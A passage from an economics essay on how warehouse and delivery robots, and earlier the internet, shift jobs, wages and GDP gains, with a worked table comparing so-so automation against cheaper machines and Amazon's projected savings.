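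Research on Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues helps explain how job losses from robots can stay hidden. New service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots removed. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs, often with new tasks, and the losses fell on young people who would otherwise have started work in manufacturing. Amazon's plans for Stone Mountain would have a similar effect.

Applying the American estimate of three jobs lost per robot directly to logistics gives implausible results. If half of Amazon's million robots were in the United States, they would have removed 1.5 million jobs. Yet the whole warehousing industry employs 1.85 million people, and it grew rapidly while Amazon was installing the robots. Most of Amazon's machines only carry shelves, while the factory studies count programmable industrial robots such as welding arms.

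Cheaper delivery can also increase demand by replacing unpaid work, whereas cheaper welding doesn't help a carmaker sell many more cars. When a household orders groceries instead of driving to the shop, an employee collects the items that the customer used to collect. This shift to paid work is a large part of why warehouse jobs grew alongside robots, but it would stop protecting workers once machines could do the picking too.

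The harm from job losses also depends on where the workers live. Car factories dominate some towns, so robots there can depress a whole local economy. Delivery drivers and stockers work almost everywhere, so their job losses would be less concentrated, except in places such as the warehouse districts east of Los Angeles.

### How the internet changed work

The internet also removed jobs, mostly ones that involved passing on information. The United States had about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and 55,110 in May 2025. Newspaper publishers employed about 458,000 people in 1990 and 183,000 in 2016, although some of that decline began before the web. Bank tellers, record shops and post offices lost work too.

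The internet also created jobs that hardly existed before, such as those in web development and online advertising, and many more in logistics. American warehouses employed about half a million people in 2000 and have since added more than 1.3 million jobs, several times the number lost at travel agencies and newspapers. Online shopping was a major cause, though not the only one. Hyperlogistics would automate much of the manual work that the internet created.

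The internet's gains went mainly to people who were already doing well. Public funding brought broadband to different parts of Norway at different times. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad found in 2015 that broadband raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers and made unskilled workers worse off. It helped people whose work was solving problems and replaced some who did routine tasks.

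The internet's wage gains also depended on geography. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that American firms' investment in advanced internet technology between 1995 and 2000 was associated with faster wage growth in only about 6% of counties, which were already populous, rich and well educated.

Logistics robots would probably widen pay gaps for a different reason. They compete with people who earn well below the national average of $69,770, and their makers employ engineers who earn far more. Some logistics workers would lose more than others. A stocker earning $39,540 can find other jobs at similar pay that need little training. A heavy-truck driver who switched to driving a van would earn 18% less on average, and that assumes vans would still need drivers.

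### Large job losses with small gains

The number of jobs that machines take over is a poor guide to how much richer they make a country. The gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is:

gain = jobs automated × (yearly cost of a worker − yearly cost of a machine that does the same work)

Suppose machines replace a million logistics workers who each cost $60,000 a year:

| Cost of the machine per job | Jobs automated | Gain per year | Share of GDP |
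|---|---|---|---|
| $57,000 | 1 million | $3 billion | 0.01% |
| $30,000 | 1 million | $30 billion | 0.10% |
| $6,000 | 1 million | $54 billion | 0.18% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation, in which machines are just good enough to replace people. At current rental prices, a humanoid that works nearly all day at half a person's speed costs $29 an hour, compared with $30 for a worker, so it falls into this case.

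Amazon's plan falls between the first two. According to the documents, it would save about 30 cents an item. At 14 billion items a year, that is $4.2 billion a year, or $12.6 billion over three years, which matches the documents' total for 2025 to 2027. The annual saving is about $26,000 for each of the 160,000 jobs avoided. Those jobs are 0.1% of American employment, but the annual saving is only about 0.014% of GDP.

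The same imbalance applies to logistics as a whole, where the seven occupations make up 6.6% of jobs but only 4.3% of wages. Including benefits, these workers cost employers roughly $670 billion a year. If machines did all of this work at half the cost, the direct gain would be about $335 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP, and 10.2 million people would need other jobs. The gain would be less than a quarter of IT's extra gain after 1995.

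Large gains can also come with few job losses. Online shopping gave consumers gains worth up to about 1% of their spending while warehouses were hiring. A drone that brings blood to a remote Rwandan hospital replaces some trips by road, but most of its value comes from faster delivery.
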